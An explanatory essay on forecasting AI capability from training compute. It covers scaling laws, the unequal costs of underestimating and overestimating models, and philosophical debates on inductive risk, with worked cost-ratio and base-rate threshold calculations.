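# Inductive risk and unequal error costs in forecasting AI capability from training compute

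## Forecasting capability from compute, and the two ways to be wrong

Forecasting AI capability from training compute means estimating what an AI model will be able to do from the amount of calculation used to train it. Developers make these forecasts before they spend money on a large training run. Regulators rely on them to write rules for models that don't exist yet, and investors use them less formally to decide how many data centres to fund. The evidence is always incomplete, so a forecast can be too high or too low, and one of these errors often does far more harm than the other. Philosophers of science use the term *inductive risk* for the risk of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis on incomplete evidence. They disagree about whether scientists should weigh the consequences of error in their own judgements or leave that to the people who make decisions afterwards.

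### Compute, loss and scaling laws

A large language model consists mostly of adjustable numbers called parameters, often many billions of them. During pretraining, the first stage of training, the model predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts the parameters to improve later predictions. *Training compute* is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, that training takes. This total is different from a chip's speed, which is the number of operations it can perform per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ in a week.

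As a rule of thumb, training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each training token: two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) lists 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens for Chinchilla, a model DeepMind described in 2022. That comes to about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP, or some 3,100 A100s running at full speed for a week. Recent models generally use more, though perhaps less than outsiders suppose. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the AI developer Anthropic, disclosed in December 2026 that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10²⁶ FLOP each, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese technology report.

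*Pretraining loss* measures how badly a model predicts text that it did not see in training. It is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, averaged over a long text, so a lower loss is better. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity as a common measure for AI developers. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, his counterpart at Anthropic, Kaplan (2026), stressed that the loss describes only the raw pretrained model. It does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which a model learns, among other things, to solve science problems and write code.

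In 2020 Kaplan and several colleagues published the paper that made *scaling laws* famous. A scaling law is a fitted curve that relates a model's loss, or its score on some task, to its compute, size or data. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) attributes the paper's influence to the range of its curves, which held over many orders of magnitude, so a developer could use small, cheap models to predict the loss of a large, expensive one. A *scaling extrapolation* extends a curve beyond the models used to fit it.

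A recent example comes from a European project to build open language models. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, trained models of 47 million to 1.7 billion parameters on up to 300 billion tokens. For the lowest loss L that a given compute budget C can buy, they obtained

L(C) = 1.030 + 60.894 × C^(−0.084)

The constant 1.030 is a floor, the estimated loss that would remain no matter how much compute was used, because text is never fully predictable. The formula gives a loss of 2.30 at 10²⁰ FLOP and 2.08 at 10²¹ (perplexities of about 10 and 8). Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the loss above the floor by about 18%, so halving it takes nearly 4,000 times as much compute.

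### From compute to what a model can do

To forecast what a model can do from its training compute, a forecaster has to predict its loss, use the loss to estimate its test scores, and then infer from those scores what it can do outside the tests. Heim and Koessler describe much the same chain but extend it from capability to risk. Because none of the correlations in the chain is perfect, they call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

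The step from compute to loss is the best understood, but it still adds error. The same compute can produce different losses, because a developer can divide it between model size and data well or badly. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on the same compute with a quarter as many parameters. The choice of curve matters too. Ajroldi and colleagues fitted two formulas to the same runs and tested both on their largest models, which they had left out of the fit. The typical errors were small, 0.017 for the older formula and 0.006 for the newer. But the older formula gave a loss floor of 1.42 and the newer gave 1.03, and this difference matters more the further one extrapolates. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, saw a similar effect when they fitted one formula to separate samples of training runs. The curves agreed near the data but diverged far beyond it.

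A scaling law also describes results under a particular training method, and methods change. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that the loss of OpenAI's models (on a logarithmic scale of perplexity) has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than it did between 2022 and 2025. Their data track loss by release date, so they do not separate the effect of larger training runs from that of better methods. Either way, anyone who extended the earlier trend would have expected weaker models in 2026 than OpenAI produced.

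The step from loss to test scores is rougher. Forecasters often assume an S-shaped curve: the score sits near chance while the loss is high, climbs through a middle range and then flattens near the top. Take an invented multiple-choice test on which guessing earns 25%, with the steepest part of the climb at a loss of 2.00:

score = 25 + 75 / (1 + e^(10 × (L − 2)))

On this invented test, the OpenEuroLLM losses translate to scores of 28% at 10²⁰ FLOP, 48% at 10²¹, and 81% at 10²², so a slow, smooth decline in loss becomes a rapid rise in score. The conversion also magnifies errors in predicted loss. On 112 expensive training runs not used in the fit, *Skaling* (2026) reports an average error in predicted loss of 0.60% for its new formula, against roughly 2.3% for the older one. Around a loss of 2.00, an error of 0.60% either way puts the forecast score anywhere from 60% to 65%, while an error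 of 2.3% puts it anywhere from 54% to 71%.

Real tests are less orderly than this one. Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, point out that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off and a few get worse. They compared several ways of predicting task scores and gave the S-curve method the true loss, because predicting the loss as well "introduces a second source of error". The method was still off by an average of 3.56 percentage points across 66 tasks.

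Models with equal loss can differ in ability. Lourie and colleagues rely on earlier evidence that equal loss means equal ability when the pretraining data are the same, but they warn that this relationship breaks when the data change. Training after pretraining can also create differences in ability. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

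Some researchers are more hopeful and leave out the loss. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) fits benchmark accuracy directly to training compute and finds the relation predictable. If that holds up widely, it removes one source of error, but benchmark scores can still overstate or understate a model's ability in the world. The research group Epoch AI observes that developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks without making it better in general, and that benchmarks rarely reflect the complexity of real work. A good score may therefore overstate the model's ability. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, found that tests with the usual limits on how much compute an AI agent may use can understate what it can do. AISI's *More compute, more capability* adds that underestimates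 become more consequential as people give agents more autonomy and harder tasks.

### Misses and false alarms

Many decisions need a yes-or-no answer at the end of this chain, such as whether the model can find and exploit a flaw in a company's software without human help. There are two ways to get that answer right and two ways to get it wrong.

| | The model has the capability | The model lacks the capability |
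|---|---|---|
| **The forecaster concludes that it has it** | Correct | False alarm: the forecaster overestimated the model |
| **The forecaster concludes that it lacks it** | Miss: the forecaster underestimated the model | Correct |

A *miss* is concluding that a model lacks a capability it has, and a *false alarm* is concluding that it has one it lacks. A wrong estimate leads to one of these errors only if the estimate and the true score fall on opposite sides of the decision threshold. Suppose experts treat 60% on the invented test as the mark of real competence, and a model's true score is 62%. A forecaster who predicts 71% is off by nine points but still reaches the right verdict. One who predicts 54% is off by only eight points but has a miss, because the prediction falls below 60%.

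The *onset compute* of a capability is the training compute at which it first appears, for a given state of training methods. Overestimating onset compute means underestimating what models can do, so the direction of an error is easy to mix up. If a capability appears at 10²⁵ FLOP and a forecaster expects it at 10²⁶, the forecaster will miss it in every model trained with an amount of compute between those figures. An onset estimate that is too low produces false alarms.

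With the same evidence, reducing misses usually means accepting more false alarms. Heim and Koessler argue that, because the risks are so uncertain, rules that apply above a set amount of training compute may cover many harmless models if the threshold is low and miss dangerous ones if it is high. Better evidence eases this trade-off, but it takes time and money to gather, and some decisions have to be made before it is available.

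### Two meanings of "conservative"

People on both sides of this trade-off describe their own position as conservative. A conservative scientist wants repeated results and a check that the model had not seen the test questions in training before claiming that a capability exists, and until then reports that nobody has demonstrated it. A conservative safety officer assumes that the capability exists until someone shows otherwise, and restricts the model in the meantime.

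The scientist and the safety officer both demand strong evidence before accepting a claim (a strict *evidential standard*), but they apply this standard to opposite claims. Suppose the scientist will assert that a model can do something only if the probability is at least 95%, and the safety officer will rule it out only if the probability is at most 5%. They agree at 97% and at 2%. At 40%, the scientist won't say that the model can do it, the safety officer won't say that it can't, and each considers the other reckless. Because of the errors described above, forecasts from compute will often fall in this middle range.

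Heim and Koessler's proposal resembles the safety officer's approach. It would let regulators require a few precautions for any model above a compute threshold before anyone has established what the model can do, provided that developers can drop them if later tests show they are unnecessary. This condition limits the harm from a false alarm. A permanent precaution would be much harder to justify at 40%.

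Calling an estimate "conservative" therefore conveys little unless the speaker says which error it guards against. In business the word often means a low estimate of what a product will achieve, while in safety work it tends to mean a high one.

### Whose error costs more

A regulator deciding whether a developer must test whether a model can help with cyberattacks has reason to fear a miss, in which the developer releases the model untested and criminals discover the capability first. A false alarm leads to unnecessary testing and perhaps a delay. This may be a heavy burden for a small company, but it is usually easier to reverse than a miss.

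An investor who borrows to build a data centre, by contrast, has more to fear from overestimating capability. The loan makes sense if the next generation of models can do work that customers will pay for. If the investor overestimates those models, the building stands half empty and the interest still falls due. A miss, or underestimate, would mean building too little and losing business to a rival, which is rarely ruinous. A hospital that wants a model to check prescriptions for dangerous combinations has even more reason to fear overestimation, since staff who trust the model too much may stop checking for themselves. Overestimates like these still count as false alarms, even though the predicted ability was welcome, because the model was credited with an ability it lacked.

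These preferences depend on the decision rather than the type of institution, so one company can hold both. Air Street Press' *Turning compute into intelligence*, published by an investment firm, describes an Anthropic team that works to reduce uncertainty before the company spends its compute, when an overestimate would waste money. When the same company decides how closely to guard the finished model against theft, an underestimate is the worse error. A single forecast may inform several such decisions at once.

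Building caution into the forecast itself is awkward because different errors harm different readers. Suppose the evidence supports a 40% chance that next year's models will be able to break into well-defended computer systems unaided. A forecaster worried about regulators being caught unprepared might publish 70% to be safe, and an investor in security software may then lose money on a boom that never comes. A forecaster worried about the investor might publish 20% and leave the regulator unprepared. The forecaster could instead publish 40% and let readers allow for the harm each error would do them. But this assumes that readers know how to do so, and that the forecaster can arrive at 40% without first deciding how much evidence is enough. Should the unequal consequences of error change what a forecaster believes, what the forecaster reports, or only what people do with the report?

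## The argument that the stakes set the standard of evidence

The philosopher Richard Rudner made the best-known case for letting the consequences of a mistake affect a scientist's conclusions in a six-page essay from 1953, *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* ("qua" means "in the role of"). He argued that even a scientist with no human weaknesses would have to make ethical judgements as part of the scientific work itself. This went further than saying that values influence which topics scientists study, or that scientists sometimes see what they hope to see, which few people denied.

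### Rudner's argument

Audi (1982), in *On the Moral Neutrality of Scientific Acceptance*, breaks the argument into steps, which run roughly as follows:

1. Scientists, in their role as scientists, accept or reject hypotheses.
2. Evidence never proves a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough.
3. How strong is strong enough depends on how bad it would be, ethically, to get the answer wrong.
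4. Therefore scientists, in their role as scientists, make value judgements.

Rudner took his main examples from quality control. One manufacturer needs to know that a drug does not contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient, and another needs to know that a batch of machine-stamped belt buckles has no defects. Suppose that samples make each hypothesis 99% probable. Although the evidence is equally strong, most people would ship the buckles and hold back the drug, because a mistake about the drug would be much more serious. *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (Jeffrey, 1956) quotes Rudner's statement that the required strength of evidence depends on "the importance, in the typically ethical sense, of making a mistake".

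Critics mostly attack the argument's premises, because its logic is valid. In *The validity of the argument from inductive risk*, Brown and Stegenga (2024) found a flaw in what they consider the best formal version, by Joyce Havstad, but repaired it with a small amendment.

The term *inductive risk* came later, in a 1965 essay by Carl Hempel. *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) recounts his argument that we can't judge a rule for accepting hypotheses until we have decided how good or bad each possible outcome would be, whether the verdict is correct or mistaken. For research with no practical aim, he thought the relevant goods were scientific, such as reliable and systematic knowledge. He also insisted that a value judgement can never count for or against a hypothesis and can only affect how much evidence we should require before accepting it.

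### Dioxin and the choices before the verdict

Rudner and Hempel were concerned with the end of an inquiry, when a scientist has gathered the evidence and must reach a conclusion. Douglas argued that scientists run inductive risks well before then, and used cancer studies of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, to show where. Toxicologists gave rats daily doses for two years and compared their cancer rates with those of undosed rats. Regulators relied on the results to limit human exposure, so a false positive would tend to burden industry with needless rules, and a false negative would leave the public with too little protection.

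Before the experiment, the toxicologists had to choose a level of statistical significance, which determines how large a difference between the two groups must be before they attribute it to the dose. A stricter level produces fewer false positives and more false negatives. Only a better study reduces both, and in the 1990s a two-year study of 200 rats cost about $3 million.

The most influential study of dioxin, which Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978, focused attention on liver tumours in female rats. A pathologist re-examined the same slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. Each reading produced different tumour counts. The seven pathologists disagreed and settled the classifications by majority vote, and the state of Maine later relaxed its dioxin rules based on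 their results. A pathologist who calls every borderline growth benign will miss some cancers, while one who calls them all malignant will report cancers that aren't there. Hiding which rats had received which dose would normally keep such habits from skewing the comparison, but it could not do so here because the higher doses had visibly damaged the liver, and most of the borderline growths were in those livers.

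Even with agreed tumour counts, the toxicologists disagreed about what the data meant. Rats on the two higher doses had significantly more tumours than undosed rats, and rats on the lowest dose did not. The lowest dose may have been safe, or it may have caused cancer too rarely for the study to detect. With 50 rats at each dose, an added cancer risk of 1% would have a 60% chance of producing no extra cases. On the other hand, eight of the nine cancerous livers at the middle dose also showed signs of acute poisoning, which suggests that dioxin may cause liver cancer only at doses high enough to poison the liver. Countries that assumed a safe dose allowed about 100 times as much dioxin in the environment as the United States and other countries that did not.

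Douglas concluded that scientists should weigh the consequences of error at each of these points. Officials cannot do it for them later, since they usually never learn that there was a choice. Scientists need not do so when the chance of error is negligible, or when nothing outside the research field depends on the answer, as with some work on beams of atoms. In a 2009 book, *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal*, Douglas presented this use of values as part of good scientific reasoning, not merely as something scientists happen to do.

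### The same argument about training compute

A regulator might exempt all models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP from testing, relying on the claim that such models cannot find and exploit flaws in a company's software without human help. Nobody can check every model below that line, since many don't exist yet, and a single capable one would make the claim false. A forecaster who accepts the claim must therefore decide that incomplete evidence is good enough. Accepting it wrongly leads to misses, possibly many, because the exemption covers every model below the line. Rejecting it wrongly is a false alarm that makes developers of harmless models pay for unnecessary tests. If Rudner is right, the forecaster cannot say whether 90% confidence is enough without judging how bad each error would be.

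Douglas's earlier choices also have close counterparts in AI testing. Testers decide how many attempts a model gets and how much computation it may use on each, and AISI's work on test limits showed that low limits can hide ability. Testers also have to decide how to score borderline runs, such as one in which the model finds the flaw but its attack works only after a tester corrects one line of code. And when small models never succeed, forecasters have to decide whether the ability is absent or merely rare. The arithmetic is the same as for the rats. A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 60% chance of failing 50 attempts in a row, and testers would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it succeed at least once. A criminal who could afford ten thousand attempts would succeed about a hundred times.

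### Reporting a probability instead

Jeffrey argues that scientists should not accept or reject hypotheses at all. His example is the hypothesis that a batch of polio vaccine contains no active virus. A physician about to inoculate a child needs to be surer of this than a vet about to inoculate a pet monkey, but the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all must therefore fail one of them. Choosing the strictest standard doesn't help, because the vet would then throw away vaccine that was good enough for monkeys. Jeffrey proposes that the scientist instead tell both of them how probable the hypothesis is and let each decide what to do.

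This objection is especially strong for forecasts of AI capability, because a regulator and an investor who fear opposite errors may read the same figure. Neither needs to know whether the forecaster "accepts" that small models are harmless.

Rudner had anticipated this objection and replied that a scientist who settles on a probability has accepted a different hypothesis, namely that this probability is the correct one. The forecaster would still have to decide how much evidence is enough to say 10% rather than 20%. Jeffrey answered that accepting hypotheses about probabilities is no more a scientist's job than accepting any others. He can avoid an endless regress because a person can be 10% confident of something without first accepting a statement about that confidence. But Jeffrey acknowledged that his position required a satisfactory theory of how evidence fixes probabilities, which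 he did not have, and that it bore little resemblance to ordinary science, in which textbooks state the laws of electromagnetism without attaching a probability to them. He allowed that these difficulties might be fatal to his view, but said they would not make Rudner's correct.

Later defenders of Rudner pointed out that a forecaster may be unsure of the probability itself. MacGillivray (2019), in *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference*, finds this unpersuasive. Someone who thinks 5% and 15% are equally likely to be right can report 10%. The forecaster can also convey how firm the figure is, for instance by saying how far new data would probably move it.

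Douglas's point about earlier choices is harder to answer. A forecaster can decline to give a verdict on a hypothesis, but testers still have to choose a test and score borderline runs, and these choices help determine whether the reported probability is 10% or 20%. MacGillivray answers that scientists can avoid relying on single choices by using several models, varying the uncertain inputs and passing the whole spread of results to a formal analysis in which decision-makers state their values openly. This is fairly easy with scaling extrapolations, since a forecaster can fit two curves to the same runs and publish both results. It is harder with capability tests, because every additional budget or set of tasks costs money and somebody has to decide when to stop adding them.

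MacGillivray also notes that in established fields of regulation, official guidelines often make these choices for the analyst, including the choice of significance level. The institution that wrote the guidelines is then responsible for weighing the two errors, and it has more time and authority to do so than an individual pathologist or tester.

### Accepting a claim without acting on it

Isaac Levi, replying to Rudner in 1960, thought that answers like Jeffrey's conceded too much. In his view, scientists do accept hypotheses, but accepting a hypothesis is different from acting on it. As Audi explains, Levi held that people can accept a hypothesis with no practical goal in mind, and then they need not consider the consequences of acting on it wrongly. They still need some minimum probability, but it may come from the rules of inference scientists are already committed to, without a further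 value judgement. Levi thought that some scientific mistakes are worse than others only in relation to scientific aims.

Audi applies this to the drug. A researcher might accept that it is not toxic, and even take it in an emergency, but still plan more tests and refuse to support its general use. There is no contradiction in this, because being convinced of something is a different state of mind from being ready to stake other people's lives on it.

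Norton (2021), in *Epistemic Virtues and Epistemic Values*, makes a similar case and objects that Rudner's examples are unusual, because most scientific hypotheses carry no visible risk of harm to people. When Niels Bohr proposed his model of the atom in 1913, he could hardly have raised his evidential standard to allow for nuclear weapons. Rudner had cited the Manhattan Project scientists, who needed to be sure that the first atomic bomb would not set off a chain reaction and destroy the planet. Norton agrees that advising the project's leaders on this risk called for an ethical judgement, but he thinks the scientists made it as members of society. In his view, their scientific task was to work out how strongly the evidence supported the hypothesis, which required no ethics.

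Douglas replies that scientists have public authority, so other people will act on what a scientist announces as true, and some of them may be harmed if it is false. A scientist who can foresee this is as responsible for a careless statement as anyone else would be. Levi's distinction still holds for conclusions that a researcher reaches privately or uses as working assumptions among colleagues. It is much less help to a forecaster when a regulator asks whether models below 10²⁵ FLOP are harmless, because the regulator intends to act on the answer. Even if the forecaster is then speaking as a citizen, as Norton could say, the forecaster still has to decide what to tell the regulator.

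Uygun Tunç and Tunç (2025) present the newest version of the objection in *Is the value-free ideal of science untenable?* They accept that scientists can always be wrong, but deny that this makes scientific standards arbitrary or means that ethics must help set them. They also argue that standards based on values could make consensus harder to reach, because more evidence can be hoped to settle a disagreement about evidence, while a disagreement about values may never end. They add that a significance level only settles whether one set of data shows a real effect, whereas scientists accept a substantive theory after many kinds of test have ruled out the alternatives. This is a fair account of a mature science that has time to wait for more evidence. But a regulator who has to set a compute threshold before next year's models arrive can't wait for a consensus, and any threshold it sets will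 favour one error over the other.

### Hedged claims and fixed standards

Gregor Betz defended value-free science in 2013 by arguing that scientists can qualify their claims until no reasonable person would doubt them. For example, a forecaster could report test results and a range of estimates instead of announcing that models below 10²⁵ FLOP are harmless. The report might say that none of the 20 such models tested completed any of 50 tasks, and that two extrapolations put the onset compute at 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. These claims are close enough to certain to meet any standard of evidence, so the forecaster never has to weigh the costs of error.

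Betz also had a political motive, because he doubted that scientists have the authority to decide which social consequences matter most. Dressel (2022), in *Inductive risk*, explains the worry in terms of autonomy, arguing that if scientists' values shape a finding, they narrow the choices of people who rely on it but never agreed to those values. Stating the values openly helps only a little, because readers can seldom work out how different values would have changed the result. Consulting the public beforehand respects autonomy better, but it is slow and expensive, and it suits general guidelines more than the hundreds of technical choices in a single study.

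The drawback of hedging is that the regulator deciding on the exemption may read the careful sentence about 20 models and still not know whether to grant it. MacGillivray's reply, that officials share the responsibility for learning to deal with uncertainty, is reasonable but incomplete. Steele (2012), in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, argues that science advisers face value judgements for deep practical reasons, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Suppose an agency's template offers only "unlikely", "possible" and "likely", and defines "unlikely" as below 10%. A forecaster whose evidence supports anything from 5% to 15% has to choose between "unlikely", which risks a miss, and "possible", which risks a false alarm, and the evidence does not favour either.

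Dressel thinks hedging works in some cases, but that in many others a claim weak enough to be certain would be too weak to be useful. Forecasts from compute include both kinds of case. A developer can plan a budget around a range for the onset compute, but a regulator has to put a single number in a rule.

Stephen John, writing in 2015 about research on neonicotinoid pesticides, argued that public scientific claims should meet one fixed, high standard of evidence. A scientist who advises one client can find out how a mistake would affect that client and adjust the standard accordingly. But a published claim reaches people whose stakes differ and whom the scientist will never meet. If each scientist adjusted the standard privately, readers could not tell how much evidence supported a claim that begins "we have established". John's reasons for a fixed standard are ethical, so his position is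 compatible with the idea that values matter in science.

A high standard of evidence protects readers from unfounded claims, but it can also delay warnings. If forecasters announce a dangerous capability only when they are 95% sure of it, they will say nothing about one that is 60% probable, and readers may take their silence as reassurance. The remedy is to require equally strong evidence for saying that a model lacks the capability, and to publish "not established either way" for everything in between. A fixed standard also moves the value judgement to whoever sets it, since they presumably choose the 95% with the usual consequences of error in mind. According to Dressel, John has more recently suggested that scientists may let values influence what they communicate if those values are compatible with the audience's own. That could suit a forecast commissioned by a single agency, but would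 be hard to apply to one that both regulators and investors read.

### Belief, assertion and action

Henschen (2021), in *How strong is the argument from inductive risk?*, thinks that philosophers trust Rudner's argument too much. He contends that its recent defenders, especially Douglas and Torsten Wilholt, have refuted neither Jeffrey nor Levi. In his view, it is still coherent to say that a scientist's real task is to assign probabilities. He also argues that the word "decision" in Rudner's argument is ambiguous, since it can mean deciding what to believe or deciding how to act. He holds that only decisions about how to act presuppose value judgements, and that a scientist as such only has to decide what to believe.

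This is a strong case against Rudner's original claim that scientists cannot avoid value judgements. Dressel supports part of it by imagining an ideal scientist who divides weight between a choice's scientific benefits and its effects on everyone else. This scientist could give science all the weight, so nobody is forced to consider the wider effects. But Dressel sides partly with Rudner on whether scientists *should* consider them. If two options are equally good for science but one is better for other people, it would be wrong to toss a coin. Suppose two sets of test tasks are equally informative and cost the same, but one is less likely to miss a dangerous ability. Testers who fear a miss more than a false alarm should use that one. Dressel believes such ties are fairly common, because thin evidence often supports a range of probabilities rather than a single figure. When the scientific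 benefits clearly favour one option, however, his ideal scientist takes it, and some philosophers think this gives too little weight to the public.

Much of the disagreement becomes easier to follow once one considers the effect of the stakes on belief, assertion and action separately.

None of these writers thinks that high stakes should directly raise or lower a *degree of belief*. In Rudner's argument, stakes change how much support a hypothesis needs but not how much it has. In Douglas's extension, stakes can affect belief indirectly, because they influence the choice of test and therefore the evidence. This is harmless when testers who fear missing a capability give the model 300 attempts instead of 50, since any change in their belief comes from learning more. It is more troubling when the same fear leads them to count every borderline run as a success, because their belief then changes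 without new evidence. Publishing both the strict count and the generous count would avoid the problem.

Rudner's argument is most persuasive when a forecaster has to assert flatly that small models can or cannot do something. Douglas and Steele strengthen it by noting that scientific advice carries authority and must take certain forms. Jeffrey and Betz show that forecasters can often give a probability or a hedged claim instead, so the argument applies in full only where neither will serve.

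Hardly anyone disputes that the stakes matter for *action*. Jeffrey's physician and vet act differently on the same probability because their stakes differ, and Levi and Norton don't object to this. Decision theorists can calculate from the cost ratio how confident a person should be before acting, and the economist Charles Manski has proposed a way to choose when there is no credible probability.

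### Why a wish or a fear is not evidence

Both sides also accept a point Douglas takes from Hempel, that wanting something to be true is no reason to think it is. An observation is evidence for a hypothesis only if it is more likely when the hypothesis is true than when it is false. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 40% chance that a model can break into a system about once in a hundred attempts, and a 60% chance that it cannot do so at all. The model then fails 50 times in a row. A model with the ability would fail 50 times in a row about 60% of the time, and a model without it would always do so, so the probability that this model has the ability falls from 40% to about 29%. After 300 straight failures, the probability would be about 3%.

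Suppose the developer badly wants the model to lack the ability. The developer would want this just as much if the model had it, so the probability stays at 40%. A safety officer's fear doesn't change it either. If the officer is afraid because of something odd in the model's logs, the forecaster should look at the logs, which may well be evidence, but the fear adds no further evidence.

Putting caution into the probability may also lead people to count the same harm twice. Suppose a regulator takes the harm of a miss into account when it decides to require tests whenever the chance of a dangerous capability exceeds 10%. A forecaster who believes the chance is 6% reports 15% to be on the safe side, which allows for that harm again. The regulator then requires tests that it would not have thought worthwhile if it had known the forecaster's real estimate.

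Wishful thinking can also affect how much evidence a developer demands. A developer eager to release a model might announce that false alarms are ruinous and that it will therefore believe in a dangerous capability only at 99.9% confidence. This has the same form as the reasoning Rudner and Douglas recommend, but in practice hardly any test result could meet such a standard, so the developer might as well ignore the results. Cases like this show why Uygun Tunç and Tunç doubt that Douglas's line between legitimate and illegitimate uses of values can hold. A partial safeguard is to fix the standard before anyone sees the results. If the developer has written down that a model with two successes in 300 attempts will count as having the capability, it cannot raise the threshold to ten after the model succeeds three times. The developer could still pick a convenient number at the start, which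 is a good reason for someone else to pick it.

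## Calculating how much caution a given cost ratio justifies

Once a regulator has judged how bad each error would be, they can calculate the right standard of evidence. The calculation uses the *cost ratio* R, which is the extra harm from a miss divided by the extra harm from a false alarm, each compared with having judged correctly. If overlooking a dangerous model does nine times as much extra harm as wrongly treating a harmless one as dangerous, R is 9. People who can't settle on R, or on any probabilities, need other rules for deciding how cautious to be.

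### The probability at which to act

Measure every cost in units of one false alarm, and let p be the probability that a model has some capability. A regulator who treats the model as capable will be wrong with probability 1 − p, so the expected extra cost is 1 − p. A regulator who treats it as incapable will be wrong with probability p, at an expected extra cost of p × R. Treating the model as capable is cheaper whenever 1 − p is less than p × R, which means whenever

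p > 1 / (1 + R)

When the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%. At R = 9 it is 10%, and at R = 99 it is 1%. An investor who would lose four times as much by overestimating a model as by underestimating it has an R of 1/4 and should wait until the probability reaches 80%. The rule can also be used to infer R from a threshold. A scientist who credits a model with an ability only when the probability is at least 95% is treating a false alarm as 19 times as bad as a miss. A safety officer who rules the ability out only when the probability is 5% or less is doing the reverse. This method fits Jeffrey's view, since the scientist supplies p and somebody else supplies R.

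Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derived the same threshold for computer programs that sort cases into two classes. Elkan showed that the four costs, one for each combination of verdict and truth, affect the best decision only through a single number. The formula assumes that each mistake costs more than the correct verdict in the same case. If that fails for one of the two mistakes, the same verdict is always best, whatever the evidence.

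One of Elkan's examples is a bank deciding whether to approve a credit card payment. The bank loses the whole amount if it approves a fraudulent payment, and gains about $20 if it refuses one, because it may prevent further fraud. Refusing an honest payment costs about $20 in annoyance, and approving one earns 2% of the amount. For a $1,000 payment, a miss therefore costs $1,020 more than the correct decision and a false alarm costs $40 more, so R is about 25 and the bank should refuse if the chance of fraud exceeds 4%. For a $50 payment, the differences are $70 and $21, and the threshold rises to 23%.

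A regulator will likewise need different thresholds for different decisions about the same model. For the same capability, R may be large if a false alarm means two more weeks of testing, but it will be much smaller if a false alarm keeps a useful model off the market for a year. Kaivanto (2025), in *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle*, argues that general-purpose models have so many uses that nobody can credibly identify the costs of misjudging them. That is a good reason not to assign one R to a whole model. The argument is weaker for a narrower question, such as whether to require a test for hacking ability before release, although the regulator's estimate of R would still be rough.

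People can also get R badly wrong by using the total cost of each error instead of its extra cost compared with a correct judgment. *Adjusting Inferential Thresholds to Reflect Non-Epistemic Values* (Kaivanto and Steel, 2019) reproduces 1991 estimates of the costs of correct and incorrect lead poisoning diagnoses. A missed case cost $6,159 and a detected case $4,361, so missing a case cost an extra $1,798. A false alarm cost $168 and a correct all-clear $63, a difference of $105. R was therefore about 17 and the bar about 5.5%. Dividing $6,159 by $168 would have given an R of 37 and a bar of 2.7%.

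The same correction applies to a dangerous AI model. R should include only the harm that a correct verdict would have prevented. If criminals could get an equally capable model elsewhere a week later, or if the regulator has no power to act on the verdict, a miss may add little harm, however alarming the capability is. Douglas wrote mostly about scientists' responsibility for the harm their errors cause, but Kaivanto and Steel argue that the benefits of a correct verdict must also count, because a missed diagnosis often harms patients by depriving them of treatment.

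### Why base rates matter as much as costs

A tester usually starts with a score, and the chance that a model with that score has a capability depends partly on how common the capability is. If one model in a thousand has it, even an impressive score may be more likely to come from an incapable model that got lucky than from a capable one. Signal detection theory is a method for choosing how high a noisy score must be before concluding that something is present. Doctors, weather forecasters and fraud investigators already use it. Kaivanto and Steel brought it into the debate over Rudner's argument because philosophers kept writing that the stakes should raise or lower the standard of evidence without working out by how much.

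Imagine lowering the cutoff a little at a time. Each step catches a larger share of the capable models and flags a larger share of the incapable ones. Plotting the first share against the second gives a curve, and its slope at any point is the gain in the first share for each unit of increase in the second. At first the slope is steep, because very high scores come mostly from capable models, and then it flattens. The regulator should keep lowering the cutoff until the slope has fallen to

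slope = [(1 − b) / b] × (1 / R)

where b is the *base rate*, the fraction of all the models that have the capability. This is Kaivanto and Steel's optimality condition in slightly different notation. It agrees with the earlier rule, because a model that scores exactly at this cutoff has a probability of 1/(1 + R) of being capable.

Kaivanto and Steel's tuberculosis example shows the size of the effect. In 1971 Lusted asked physicians to value right and wrong diagnoses, and their answers implied that a miss was 400 times as bad as a false alarm. The factors they were asked to value included the patient's and society's welfare, and also the physician's self-esteem and fee. Kaivanto and Steel used this ratio as R for three populations and assumed a fairly weak test, on which the scores of sick and healthy people follow bell curves one standard deviation apart.

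In the United States, where the estimated prevalence of tuberculosis is 5 in 10,000, the best cutoff catches only about 14% of the people who have the disease and flags fewer than 2% of those who don't. In Romania, with about 12 cases in 10,000, the best cutoff catches 40% and flags 10%. In Lusaka province in Zambia, with 87 in 10,000, it catches 96% and flags 78%. The American cutoff misses most cases, even though missing a case is 400 times worse than a false alarm, because there are about 2,000 healthy Americans for every sick one. A lower cutoff would flag so many healthy people that the harm from the added false alarms would outweigh the benefit of catching more cases.

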